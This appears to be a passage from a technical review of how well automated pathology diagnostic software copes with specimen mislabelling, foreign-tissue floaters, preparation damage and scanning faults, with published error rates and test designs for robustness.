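# Robustness of Automated Diagnostic Systems to Specimen and Labelling Anomalies

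## How tissue becomes a slide and how software reads it

Automated diagnostic systems are programs that take an image of a patient's body or tissue and return a diagnosis, a grade or a probability of disease. In pathology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, the input is usually a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of an entire glass slide. Developers mostly train and test these programs on clean, correctly labelled slides. Laboratories also produce slides with folds, blurred areas or fragments of another patient's tissue, samples too small to judge, and specimens labelled with the wrong name. These are all anomalies, meaning anything about a specimen, its image or its label that departs from what the system assumes. A system is robust to an anomaly if it still gives the right answer when the anomaly is present, or gives no answer and passes the case to a person.

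The source of an anomaly and whether a program could detect it depend on how the laboratory makes the slide and how the program processes the scan. Prostate biopsy is a useful example because the specimens are small, numerous and hard to tell apart.

### From the needle to the scanner

A urologist who suspects cancer takes thin cores of tissue, often twelve, from the prostate with a needle. Staff put the cores into containers of formalin, a formaldehyde solution that stops decay and stiffens the tissue by cross-linking its proteins. In *Practical Guide to Specimen Handling in Surgical Pathology*, Lott, Tunnicliffe and colleagues (2025) advise staff to label the container in front of the patient with at least two identifiers, such as full name and date of birth, and to stick the label on the container itself, not the lid. Staff send the container with a request form that gives the patient's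 name, record number, date of birth and sex, the site of each specimen, the time of the procedure and the clinical history.

Laboratory staff check each container against its form and enter the case in the records, a step called accessioning. The case receives a number that stays with it throughout; the College of American Pathologists' *Uniform Labeling of Blocks and Slides in Surgical Pathology* (2016) uses the example S14-9999, for surgical case 9999 of 2014. Lott and colleagues advise against accessioning similar specimens one after another. Someone at the microscope will probably notice if a prostate core and a piece of skin are swapped, but two men's prostate cores look much the same.

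The specimen then goes to the bench, where a pathologist, or a trainee or assistant supervised by one, measures it, describes it and places tissue in small plastic cassettes. With a large specimen such as a colon, this person chooses which pieces to keep for the microscope, and the people and software that later examine the slides cannot see the rest. Needle cores go into the cassettes whole. EAU (2026), the European Association of Urology's prostate cancer guideline, recommends keeping cores from different sites separate, recording their number and length, and putting no more than three in a cassette.

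A processing machine removes water from the tissue with alcohol, clears the alcohol with a solvent such as xylene, and soaks the tissue in melted paraffin wax. A histotechnician, who prepares tissue for the microscope, opens the cassettes one at a time and embeds the tissue from each in a paraffin block. The position of the cores in the wax determines the plane of every later section. The technician mounts the block on a microtome, a precision slicer, and cuts sections about 4 micrometres thick. The sections flatten on a warm water bath, and the technician lifts them onto a glass slide. For prostate cores, EAU recommends cutting the block at three depths and suggests keeping spare unstained sections from in between. The slide label carries the case number, block, depth, patient's name and stain. Lott and colleagues warn against printing stacks of labels in advance and want someone to match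 each slide against its block before the slide leaves the room.

Staining comes next, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A thin coverslip of glass or plastic film seals the section. Then a technician loads the slide into a scanner, which reads a barcode on the label. LaFriniere, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Tips to Assist Implementation of Whole Slide Imaging*, describe how the barcode automatically sends the scan to the correct place in the archive. If the label is on the wrong slide, the scan goes to the wrong case. They also warn that tissue too near the edge of the glass can fall outside the scanned area and be missing from the image.

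By now perhaps half a dozen people have handled the tissue. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, remind software developers that the image is a product of skilled manual work, and that nobody can reverse the effects of handling on the tissue.

### From the scan to an answer

A large scan can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes, far too large for a graphics processor to handle at once, so software cuts it up. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) described CLAM, a pipeline whose steps developers still use. The program first separates tissue from bare glass and divides the tissue into small squares called patches, typically 256 by 256 pixels. In *GCE-MIL* (2026), each slide has from hundreds to tens of thousands of patches.

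A neural network called the encoder then turns patch i into a feature vector hᵢ, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers that describes what the patch looks like. Patches with similar glands should get similar vectors. A colour patch of this size holds 196,608 values, so the vector is 192 times smaller. A reduction of that order let Lu and colleagues train on thousands of slides within hours on a consumer-grade workstation.

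The remaining difficulty is to get from thousands of vectors to one answer, when the training data supply only one label per slide: "cancer", with no mark to show where. A plain average drowns a small tumour among benign patches. Keeping only the highest-scoring patch wastes data, since a single patch per slide then drives each training update. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average whose weights the network learns, a method now known as attention pooling. A small network gives each patch a score,

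sᵢ = w · tanh(V hᵢ),

where training sets the numbers in the vector w and the matrix V. The scores become weights,

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)),

so that every weight is positive and all of them sum to 1. The summary of the slide is then

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ.

If only one of a slide's 1,000 patches contains cancer, a plain average gives that patch a weight of 0.001. If the network scores it 7 and every other patch 0, its weight in z rises to e⁷/(e⁷ + 999), or about 0.52.

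Since the exponential is never zero, every patch that passes tissue detection gets some weight in z, including patches that show a fold or another patient's tissue. The order of the patches does not affect the sum, so the basic model cannot tell that one fragment lies well apart from the rest of the core. Programs often display the weights as a heatmap to explain the answer, but according to *GCE-MIL*, training tunes them only to get the classification right, so a high weight does not prove that a patch is good evidence.

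A last layer turns z into one number for each diagnosis on a list, and normally rescales these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, so the model must answer from the list. The lung cancer grader in *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models* (2026) chooses between two answers, poorly differentiated and well to moderately differentiated. It will return one of the two even for a slide of healthy colon, possibly with high probability, because the probabilities only compare the listed answers with each other and don't measure whether either fits. A developer can add "other" to the list, but this helps mainly with slides like the "other" examples used in training.

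### Measures of accuracy

Suppose pathologists have settled the diagnosis on 100 prostate slides, 20 with cancer and 80 without, and a program labels a slide as cancer whenever it estimates the probability of cancer to be above 0.5.

| True diagnosis | Program: cancer | Program: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the program finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of benign slides that it calls benign, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 85%. It is a fairer measure than plain accuracy when one diagnosis is much more common than the other. For example, a program that called all 100 slides benign would have an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

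F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of cancer calls that are correct. Here precision is 16 of 24, or 67%, and F1 is 0.73. F1 depends on the mix of cases, so with 800 benign slides instead of 80, and the same sensitivity and specificity, it would fall to 0.28.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer slide scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It does not depend on the 0.5 threshold. The 100 slides make 1,600 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 means that the program ranks 1,520 of them correctly; guessing gives 0.5. Lu and colleagues reported 0.953 for finding breast cancer in lymph nodes on public slides, and 0.934 on 133 slides from Brigham and Women's Hospital. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but sensitivity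 at the old threshold may fall sharply. All these measures also assume that each slide has a correct answer on the list, so they don't cover a slide of stomach, which has no row in the table.

### Single-task, foundation and vision-language models

A single-task model learns one job from slides with known answers. GleasonAI was trained this way to detect and grade prostate cancer directly from the pixels of biopsy images. The European Association of Urology (EAU) accepts that grading programs can match experienced specialists, but wants larger prospective studies before clinics use them routinely.

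A foundation model first learns from a huge collection of slides without diagnoses, through tasks such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Developers then reuse its feature vectors for many purposes, adding a new pooling step and list of diagnoses each time. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026) reports that UNI learned from more than 100 million patches, taken from over 100,000 slides and 20 tissue types, and *PRISM* (2026) lists 3.1 million slides for Virchow2. *DARE* (2026) describes foundation models as the dominant source of patch features and adds that most methods for classifying slides assume that test slides resemble the training slides. *FFM-CP* (2026) cites a benchmark of 32 foundation models on 41 tasks in which no model performed best on every task.

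Broad training does not guarantee stable results. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) includes an exploratory comparison of GleasonAI with two foundation models on archived biopsies. The foundation models' pooling and classification parts were trained on the same data as GleasonAI. In one of the two archives, the foundation models were more sensitive than GleasonAI in 13 of 14 regions but less specific in most. GleasonAI's results were more stable over time.

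Vision-language models learn from images together with text. CONCH was trained on about 1.17 million image–caption pairs, which lets it classify a patch by comparing it with written descriptions. PathChat answers typed questions about regions of a slide, and SlideChat answers them about whole slides. Because free-text answers are not limited to a fixed list of labels, a model of this sort could in principle reply that the tissue is not prostate.

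Current evidence makes it doubtful that slide-reading models would react to a fold in the tissue or to the wrong organ. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), researchers gave models the whole slide, then only the diseased area, then a blank image, and most of the models returned identical predictions all three times. A model that gives the same answer for a blank image will not react to a fold or to the wrong organ. Because the most common diagnosis is often correct, a model can score well from the wording of the question alone. *One state, many questions* (2026) cites other controlled tests in which models kept much of their accuracy without the image.

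### What the pathologist has besides the image

The pathologist starts with the request form, because the patient's history can distinguish diseases that look identical on a slide. Dammak and colleagues give the example of ulcerative colitis and a colitis that accompanies diverticula. In their account, the pathologist next checks the slide against the bench description and the block. If the bench recorded three cores and the slide shows two, something has gone wrong, but a model that receives only the scan has no recorded count to compare with the slide.

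A prostate case may include slides from a dozen sites, cut at three depths in each block, and the diagnosis may come from a different block from the one on the screen. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *PathStream* that pathologists build up evidence across regions and magnifications, while most existing software works from selected regions or a fixed view. Developers have begun to test models on whole cases, and *CaseScope* (2026) is one benchmark for this.

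Pathologists can recognize normal tissue from the entire body, including types that no prostate program has a category for. A strip of rectal lining in a prostate core is unremarkable if the needle went in through the rectum, but a pathologist who sees stomach lining there will ask how it got in.

Finally, a pathologist who cannot read a slide can ask for another. If a fold covers the suspicious glands, a technician can usually cut a fresh section from the block, and can use the spare unstained sections for further stains. Dammak and colleagues point out that an algorithm typically has to work with the scan it receives, so a defect that is a small inconvenience for the laboratory can make the software fail. The pathologist can also leave the diagnosis open. The EAU's list of report terms includes a small group of atypical glands "suspicious for cancer", a finding in fewer than 5% of prostate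 biopsies. When urologists biopsied such patients again, they found cancer in 31%. A model that can only answer "cancer" or "benign" must put those patients in one group or the other.

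## What goes wrong with specimens and labels, and how often

Anomalies in pathology fall into five classes: wrong identity, foreign tissue, unrepresentative samples, damage during preparation, and scanning or data faults. Most arise during the manual steps between collecting the specimen and scanning the slide.

| Class | Where it arises | What the pathologist sees | What the pathologist does |
|---|---|---|---|
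| Wrong identity: patient, body site, side, block or slide | Clinic or operating theatre, accessioning, bench, microtome | Often nothing. Sometimes the tissue does not fit the request form, the bench description or the block | Holds the report, traces the specimen back step by step, orders a DNA test if doubt remains |
| Foreign tissue | Bench tools, shared processing fluids, embedding, water bath, staining machine | A fragment that lies apart from the rest, or is the wrong kind of tissue | Looks for the fragment at other depths and in the block, then disregards it, notes it or has it tested |
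| Unrepresentative sample: too little tissue, lesion missed, wrong specimen type, tissue lost in cutting | The biopsy itself, choice of pieces at the bench, embedding, trimming of the block | Scant tissue, or healthy tissue where other tests pointed to a tumour | Orders deeper sections, goes back to the stored specimen, asks for a new biopsy |
| Damage in preparation: poor fixation, crush, folds, knife marks, bubbles, bad stain | Biopsy forceps, formalin, microtome, staining, coverslipping | Smudged nuclei, dark creases, straight scratches, pale or uneven colour | Reads around the damage, or asks for a new section or stain |
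| Scanning and data faults: blur, missed tissue, wrong stain or organ in the record | Scanner, image archive, laboratory database | Blurred patches, stripes, an incomplete image, a stain that does not match its name | Orders a new scan or looks at the glass slide |

Published error rates are variously given per case, specimen, block or slide. If 1.1 in every 1,000 slides are mislabelled and the errors are independent, a case with 12 slides has about a 1.3% chance of containing at least one mislabelled slide.

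### Wrong identity

One of the most comprehensive counts of labelling errors comes from a survey of 136 institutions that the College of American Pathologists reported in 2011. Staff recorded every mislabelling they noticed for eight weeks, or until they had 30. They found 1.1 errors per 1,000 cases, 1.0 per 1,000 specimens, 1.7 per 1,000 blocks and 1.1 per 1,000 slides. Of the 1,811 errors, 30.4% arose when technicians cut sections, 21.7% when staff labelled blocks, and 20.9% before the specimen reached accessioning.

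*Specimen labeling errors in surgical pathology* (2010) reports one laboratory's review of 18 months of its own work, which found 75 labelling errors, or 0.25% of cases. In 55 (73%) the slides were assigned to the wrong patient, and in 18 (24%) the body site was wrong. The laboratory traced 52 errors (69%) to the gross room, where specimens are examined and cut. The survey of 136 institutions traced a much smaller share to that room, but it listed block labelling as a separate step, and many laboratories label their cassettes in the gross room.

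Mistakes about the site often involve names that look or sound alike. *Application of Information Link Control in Surgical Specimen Near-Miss Events* reports that one hospital in southern China recorded 17 errors in specimen names in 2021, most of which confused left with right, or the upper, middle and lower parts of an organ. Stanton (2025), in *Quality Improvement*, describes a women's and children's hospital in Singapore where staff mixed up endometrial and endocervical curettings, which are scrapings from the lining and the neck of the womb.

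Some hospitals report far higher rates. In *Evaluation of errors related to surgical pathology specimens of different hospital departments*, Tabatabaee, Ghavami and colleagues (2023) compared labels with request forms for 5,617 specimens at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran, and found 646 errors (11.5%). Part of the difference comes from what counted as an error, since the total includes 76 labels that lacked the details of the technician who filled them in. But 219 specimens (3.9%) did not match their labels, still dozens of times the American rate. Tabatabaee and colleagues blame the hospital's lack of methods for preventing errors.

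Laboratories catch most of the errors they know about soon after making them. Across 136 institutions, staff usually noticed a wrong label at the next step or the one after, for instance when someone compared a new slide with its block. They corrected 96.7% of errors before the report went out and issued corrected reports for 3.2%. They judged that 1.3% had affected patient care. Laboratories that accessioned cases one at a time rather than in batches mislabelled fewer slides.

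Clinical laboratories in general, which mostly handle blood and urine, do somewhat worse. In *Identification errors involving clinical laboratories* (2006), 120 institutions caught 85% of their identification errors before releasing results. About one error in 18 led to an adverse event, usually an inconvenience with no lasting harm.

The few pathology errors that go undetected can do great damage. The College's labelling guideline cites a review of 227 investigations in the US veterans' health system, eight of which concerned mislabelled pathology material that had seriously harmed patients. Surgeons had unnecessarily removed a lobe of a lung, a prostate and a uterus. The guideline also cites 272 malpractice claims against pathologists, of which 13 arose from specimen mix-ups and two from mislabelled slides.

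### Swaps that only DNA tests find

A swap between two men's prostate cores can pass every check in the laboratory, but a DNA test can detect it. The test compares short tandem repeats, which are places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. The clinic takes a cheek swab from the patient at the time of the biopsy and sends it separately to a DNA laboratory, which later compares it with the biopsy tissue. If the two profiles differ, the tissue or the swab came from someone else. If the tissue gives a mixture of profiles, another person's cells have contaminated it.

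Pfeifer and Liu (2013), in *Rate of occult specimen provenance complications in routine clinical practice*, analysed almost 13,000 prostate biopsies that had undergone a DNA provenance test in routine care. None of the biopsies with provenance complications had shown any earlier sign of a problem. CAP Today's *An estimate of specimen identification error* (2013) explains that the data came from Strand Analytical Laboratories, which sells the test. Grand Rounds in Urology's *Clinical Experience with a DNA Specimen Provenance Assay* (2019) gives results for a later and larger group of prostate patients, whose tissue came from 95 laboratories. Fine, Kenler and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of misattributed specimen provenance among surgical breast biopsies*, report on breast cancers that Strand tested before treatment.

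The REDUCE trial provides a count of misidentified biopsies from outside routine care. It assigned 8,231 men to the drug dutasteride or a placebo for four years and scheduled prostate biopsies at two and four years. After finding that three biopsies had been matched to the wrong men, the investigators DNA-tested all the scheduled biopsies.

| Series | Tested | Complete switches | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
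| Pfeifer and Liu | Almost 13,000 prostate biopsies | 0.26% | 0.67% |
| Grand Rounds in Urology | 52,610 prostate patients | 89 (0.17%) | 970 (1.84%) |
| Fine and colleagues | 3,545 breast cancer cases | 6 (0.17%) | 9 (0.25%) |
| REDUCE, year 2 | 6,458 prostate biopsies | 26 (0.4%) | Not reported |
| REDUCE, year 4 | 4,777 prostate biopsies | 1 (0.02%) | Not reported |

In the three commercial series, roughly one patient in 400 to 600 had a result that appeared to be based on someone else's tissue. Ordinary checks had missed these errors, so they are in addition to the mislabelling that staff notice and correct.

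The rates also depend on how carefully people handle specimens. The 26 mismatched biopsies in year 2 of REDUCE came from 13 handling errors, because each swap put two biopsies under the wrong names. The investigators then tightened sample handling, and by year 4 only one biopsy was mismatched. In the 52,610 prostate patients, the switch rate fell from 0.24% to 0.09% over four successive periods, while contamination stayed between 1.75% and 1.93%. Better labelling probably does little to reduce contamination, which comes from shared tools and fluids.

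The commercial figures are best treated as estimates. Urologists chose to buy the test, so their practices may not be typical, and staff who knew about the checks may have been more careful than usual. The reference swab can also come from the wrong patient, and in most cases Pfeifer and Liu could not tell whether the mistake lay with the biopsy or with the reference sample. In REDUCE, 31 of 6,733 reference blood samples (0.5%) did not match the man's verified profile, about the same rate as for the biopsies in year 2. Some of the switches in the commercial series may therefore be swab mix-ups in which the diagnosis went to the right patient.

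Testing only tissue that shows cancer also undercounts swaps. *DNA analysis for prostate specimen verification* (Salib and Mark, 2021) describes the routine at a Philadelphia hospital, where the pathology laboratory sends tissue for DNA testing only if it shows cancer. The breast series also consisted entirely of cancer diagnoses. If a man with cancer and a man without it have their cores swapped, testing positive biopsies finds the healthy man wrongly diagnosed with cancer. It does not test the tissue filed under the name of the man with cancer, who has been told that he is well. REDUCE tested the scheduled biopsies whatever the diagnosis, which is one reason its counts are valuable despite their age.

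More recent DNA checks mostly concern samples that laboratories had sequenced for other reasons. *Genetic sex validation for sample tracking in next-generation sequencing clinical testing* reports that two laboratories in an American programme compared the genetic sex of 25,015 clinical samples with the sex in the patient's record and found 110 mismatches. Staff had explained 66 of these: 54 were clerical or shipping errors, eight patients had received stem cell or bone marrow transplants, and four were transgender. A sex check cannot detect a swap between two women or two men. *Genotyping from targeted NGS data based on a small set of SNPs* reports matching samples from 1,441 patients by their individual genetic variants, which revealed three swaps, seven mislabelled samples and one unexplained mismatch. For swapped biopsies, the older series in the table remain the best evidence.

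### Foreign tissue

A contaminant is tissue on a slide that comes from another patient or another specimen. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2024) lists the main routes. A dirty tool at the bench can carry a scrap of one specimen into the next. Loose fragments can also drift between cassettes in the processing machine, which treats tissue from many patients in the same fluids. In both cases the scrap ends up in the wax block and appears in successive sections. A fragment can also float off one section in the water bath and settle on the next. This kind of contaminant is not in the block and is called a floater.

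*Extraneous tissue in surgical pathology* (Gephardt and Zarbo, 1996) reports the largest count of contaminated slides, made in 275 laboratories in 1994. Pathologists reading new slides noted contaminants on 2,074 of 321,757 (0.6%). When they went back over 57,083 slides, they found contaminants on 1,653 (2.9%). The American Society of Cytopathology attributes the higher rate to the second reading being a deliberate search. The positions of the fragments support this, because pathologists concentrating on a diagnosis tend to notice a stray fragment if it is next to the tissue they are studying. Of the contaminants found in ordinary reading, 59.5% lay near the diagnostic tissue, compared with 25.3% of those found on re-reading.

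Layfield, Witt and colleagues (2011), in *Extraneous Tissue*, found a much wider gap between recorded and observed rates. Quality records for 521,661 slides listed 65 floaters, about 0.01%, but a direct examination of 1,000 other slides found 12, or 1.2%. The most recent count, *Erroneous Patient Tissue Contaminants in 1574 Surgical Pathology Slides* (Lamothe, Peric and colleagues, 2023), found benign contaminants on 52 slides, or 3.3%, which agrees with the re-reading from 1994. It counted only fragments of a reasonable size. Studies that look for contaminants therefore find them on roughly 1% to 3% of slides, and the rate does not seem to have fallen in 30 years.

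Researchers disagree about where most floaters come from. Layfield and colleagues attributed about 60% to the water bath, because 37 of their 65 fragments appeared at only one depth. But a fragment that lands on the slide in the staining machine would also appear at only one depth. In *Tissue floaters and contaminants in the histology laboratory*, Platt, Sommer and colleagues (2009) searched the baths directly and found a single tissue fragment in 13 water baths holding 195 litres, but abundant fragments in the stain baths. When they ran blank slides through the stainer, 8% picked up tissue. *Measurement of stainer bath contamination and evaluation of common mitigation strategies* reports contaminated stain baths in all the laboratories it covered around the world. Each stainer held an average of eight tissue types, and some of the tissue was malignant. The evidence is therefore stronger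 for the stainer than for the water bath, although pathologists might overlook many of the fragments, some of which consist of only two or three cells.

To recognize a contaminant, pathologists consider its size, its distance from the rest of the tissue, whether it is folded or slightly out of focus, and above all whether that kind of tissue belongs in the specimen. A piece of colon in a biopsy of the womb lining is easy to dismiss if it appears at only one depth, but a fragment of prostate cancer among another man's prostate cores is much harder to dismiss. In doubtful cases, laboratories can use DNA fingerprinting or stain the X and Y chromosomes, since cells with a Y chromosome in a woman's biopsy probably came from someone else. Libre Pathology's *Tissue floater* advises pathologists to investigate and report any malignant tissue that appears foreign to the case.

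Most contaminants do no harm. In the 1994 study, 12.7% of those found in ordinary reading were tumour, and pathologists judged that 0.4% caused severe diagnostic difficulty. On re-reading, the shares were 6.0% and 0.1%. Irmakci and colleagues estimate that a laboratory making a million slides a year will have 30,000 with contaminants, of which 120 carry a high risk of error. They combined the 3% contamination rate from re-reading with the 0.4% share from ordinary reading. Taking both figures from the same part of the study gives 26 slides a year for ordinary reading and 29 for re-reading. Irmakci and colleagues also note that only one of 276 legal cases over misdiagnosis involved a floater.

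### Unrepresentative samples

If a biopsy needle misses a tumour, the pathologist can read the slide correctly and still give the patient the wrong impression. The same happens if the person at the bench picks the wrong piece of a large specimen, or if a technician trims away a tiny lesion before cutting the section for the slide. Nothing in the section is abnormal, so the pathologist suspects a problem only if something else, such as a scan, a blood test or an earlier biopsy, pointed to cancer.

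*Identification of tumor specimens by DNA analysis* (Raina, Yadav and colleagues, 2011) describes a suspected specimen swap in New Delhi. Imaging and a needle sample had shown breast cancer in a woman of 45, but after surgeons removed the breast, the tissue block contained no tumour. Doctors suspected a swap because another patient with the same initials had had an operation on the same day. They could not re-examine the specimen because the laboratory had discarded it for lack of space, so a DNA laboratory compared both patients' blocks with the woman's blood. Formalin had damaged the DNA, but nine markers were readable in her block and all nine matched her blood. The odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 44,000. The other block matched at only one marker. The label was correct, and the most likely explanation was that someone at the bench had sampled the wrong part of the breast.

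Few people have counted such errors, because they leave no trace on the slide. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* covers two departments in north-west England that processed 38,824 specimens in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers confirmed 26 cases in which the diagnosis needed revision. Six of these came from inadequate sampling, and one of the six was also mislabelled. Six in 38,824 is a minimum, since a missed lesion is counted only if someone later discovers it.

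Specimens with too little tissue are easier to count, because the shortage is visible on arrival. In Mashhad, 25 of 5,617 specimens (0.4%) were too small. Tissue also runs out as laboratories use it. Salib and Mark could not verify 40 of 921 prostate specimens because too little tissue was left for the DNA test, although pathologists had already made a diagnosis from every one.

The wrong specimen type is mainly a problem for software, because a pathologist who receives a surgical specimen instead of the usual biopsy reads it as a surgical specimen.

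### Damage in preparation

Tissue that goes into formalin too late, or stays there too briefly, begins to break down, and its nuclei lose the fine detail that pathologists use to recognize cancer. Forceps can crush small samples into dark smears. A nick in the microtome blade leaves straight lines across every section. A section that does not flatten on the water bath dries with a fold, and the double layer of tissue stains darker. Spent stain produces pale slides, and trapped air leaves bubbles under the coverslip.

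If the damage is only on the slide, a technician can cut a fresh section from the block, restain a pale slide or replace a coverslip. Poor fixation and crush damage the tissue in the block permanently, so the pathologist can only look for a better-preserved area or ask for another biopsy. Laboratories try to prevent them with fixed timetables. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* (Browning, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital in Oxford where biopsies smaller than 5 millimetres spend at least two hours in formalin, and large specimens stay there overnight or for up to 24 hours.

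Browning and colleagues add that an experienced pathologist at a microscope can ignore a bubble or a fold with hardly any effect on the diagnosis, but the same defect can spoil the scan because uneven tissue throws the scanner out of focus. Laboratories seldom record such defects, since a pathologist who can still make the diagnosis has no reason to report them. ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026) reports a mean artefact burden of 1.91% per image, measured by software at a large cancer centre. This appears to be the share of tissue affected, not the share of slides.

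### Scanning and data faults

A scanner can miss pale or very small pieces of tissue, focus at the wrong height, or join neighbouring strips of the image badly. *High‐throughput whole‐slide scanning to enable large‐scale data repository building* separates these faults from slide defects because a second scan often fixes them without new tissue. In practice, slide defects can also make scans fail. In a breast pathology service, 20% of scans failed at first, partly because of folds, cracks, bubbles and uneven stain. After three months of strict checks on slides and images, the failure rate on one scanner was 2%, according to *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology*.

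Established laboratories usually report low failure rates. Browning and colleagues cite a rate of 1.19% in more than two million slides at one large centre, and under 1.5% at another, where missing tissue and poor focus made up about 60% of the errors. Their own department had a rate of 2.6% when it began scanning. Exactly what counted as a failure is not clear from these studies.

The reported rate of faults depends heavily on how they are counted. Iwuajoku, Ekici and colleagues (2025), in *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology*, scanned 20,635 slides in Munich in one month, and pathologists reported 29 of them (0.14%) as too poor to use. They asked for the glass slides in another 18 cases, ten because the scan was out of focus and three because tissue lay outside the scanned area. These counts include only faults that led a pathologist to act. In *Digital Pathology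 Implementation in Private Practice*, staff inspected the images and found significant focus errors in 3.5%, and many of those slides had bubbles, folds or too much mounting medium. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* summarizes a comparison of scanners that found errors in 8% to 61% of slides per run, depending on the machine. That study also counted barcode failures and overexposure, which may leave an image readable.

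None of these studies counts images filed under the wrong stain or organ. A pathologist sees at once that a brown antibody stain is not haematoxylin and eosin and continues without correcting the entry, so the error can stay in the database until somebody uses it to select slides for a program.

### Why recorded errors understate real ones

Staff record only the errors they notice, and they notice an error only when something looks inconsistent, so swaps between similar specimens are the most likely to go unrecorded.

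*How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024) compared blood types across sets of two or more tubes that carried the same patient's name. The types disagreed at a rate of 3.17 per 1,000, while staff had identified mislabelled tubes at a rate of 1.15 per 1,000 over the same period. If no tube is in both counts, staff had noticed about a quarter of the errors. The true fraction is probably smaller, because many people have the same blood type and a swap between two of them would not show.

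Many errors that staff notice leave no record either. A technician who spots a wrong label corrects it and goes on to the next slide. In 24% of the laboratories in the 1994 study, nobody made any note of contaminants. Pathologists who receive a blurred scan usually pick up the glass slide instead of reporting the fault, as Browning and colleagues found in their own department. Other laboratories count only amended reports, which leaves out errors that staff caught in time. *The Hidden Burden of Error in Surgical Pathology* (Katsma, 2026) describes a laboratory where observers saw 414 errors in a period when it amended 12 reports.

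Katsma's review covers 30 studies with 2.8 million cases in ten countries. Studies based on error records gave a pooled rate of 4.94 laboratory errors per 1,000 cases. Studies that used active searches, by watching staff, tracking contaminants, marking specimens with colours or testing DNA, gave 40.17. Katsma separated the two groups because the results varied so much that a single average for all laboratory studies would have had a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 300.78 per 1,000. Each group's average still combines very different errors, from typing mistakes to tissue from the wrong patient. The eightfold gap is good evidence that records miss most errors, but it does not mean that eight times as many patients are harmed, because active searches also count mistakes that staff quickly correct.

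Newer counts have the same problem. For example, *Evaluation of Pre-analytical Errors in the Histopathology Laboratory* (Rioki, Lel and colleagues, 2026) used a Kenyan hospital's registers, which contain only what staff wrote down. The 2011 survey of 136 institutions remains the best count of mislabelled blocks and slides across many laboratories, and it too relied on staff noticing the errors. It may also be out of date and overstate current error rates. According to the College's guideline, laboratories that barcoded every container, block and slide, and handled one cassette and one slide at a time, have brought their known block and slide errors close to zero.

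## How robustness to anomalies is tested

Before testing diagnostic software on an anomalous slide, testers must decide what the correct output is. A fold beside a tumour does not change the diagnosis, so the software should still report cancer. But if a technician trimmed the tumour away before cutting the section, or the tissue belongs to another patient, any diagnosis may mislead the doctor. The software should then abstain, giving no result and referring the case to a person.

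When an anomaly leaves the diagnosis unchanged, testers measure its effect as the drop in sensitivity, specificity or F1. Accuracy does not show whether a program abstained when it should have. For example, if a laboratory files one man's cancerous prostate core under a healthy man's name, a test that checks answers against the tissue will count "cancer" as correct, although the healthy man may have his prostate removed as a result.

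Testers need two rates: the share of anomalous slides that the program refers, and the share of sound slides that it refers needlessly. The first rate means little alone, because a program that referred every slide would score 100%. Suppose a program refers 80% of anomalous slides and 3% of sound ones, and 50 slides in 10,000 are anomalous. It refers 40 anomalous slides and about 299 sound ones, so only about 12% of its referrals are justified.

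### Four test designs

| Design | What goes in | What stays fixed | What testers measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated damage | Clean images that software alters at rising severity | Tissue, diagnosis, program | Drop in F1 or AUROC at each level | Damage that the simulation does not reproduce, and several defects at once |
| Added foreign patches | A real slide plus patches from another specimen | The slide's own patches, its diagnosis, the program | How many foreign patches it takes to change the slide's diagnosis | Tiny, folded or blurred fragments, and those that share a patch with the patient's tissue |
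| Real anomalous slides | Slides with natural defects, from routine work or an archive | The program | Accuracy, or detection of the defect, compared with sound slides | Defects that nobody noticed, or that are too rare to collect |
| Rescanned or restained slides | Two or more images of one glass slide | The tissue section, the program | Agreement between the answers | Faults that arose before the section reached the glass, and errors that recur on every image |

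Simulation is the easiest design to carry out, because one clean image can be turned into any number of damaged copies. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, used it to test a prostate cancer detector. They assembled six sets of 120,000 patches and kept only patches that the detector had classified correctly, so F1 started at 1. They then altered every patch in 12 ways, most of them at several levels of severity, and found that every alteration lowered F1.

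Some of that loss has little to do with damage. Two of the 12 alterations were flips and rotations, which leave the diagnosis as clear as before, yet rotation alone lowered F1 by up to 0.024. Since every patch was classified correctly before it was altered, any change to the image can only lower the score, and a few borderline patches will always be misclassified. A fairer measure of a defect is therefore how much more it lowers F1 than a rotation does.

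Severe anomalies are also difficult to score. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues blurred the patches at 16 levels and kept the label "tumour" at every level. Pathologists found the first two levels tolerable, so errors there count against the program. At the highest levels a pathologist might ask for a new scan, and a program would be right to abstain, but F1 would count the abstention as a missed cancer. Testers could avoid this by showing pathologists the same blurred images and noting the level at which they stop making a diagnosis.

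Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models with eleven kinds of alteration. They condensed each model's results for an alteration into one number, the Perturbation Performance Index (PPI), which is its average AUROC over L evenly spaced levels of severity:

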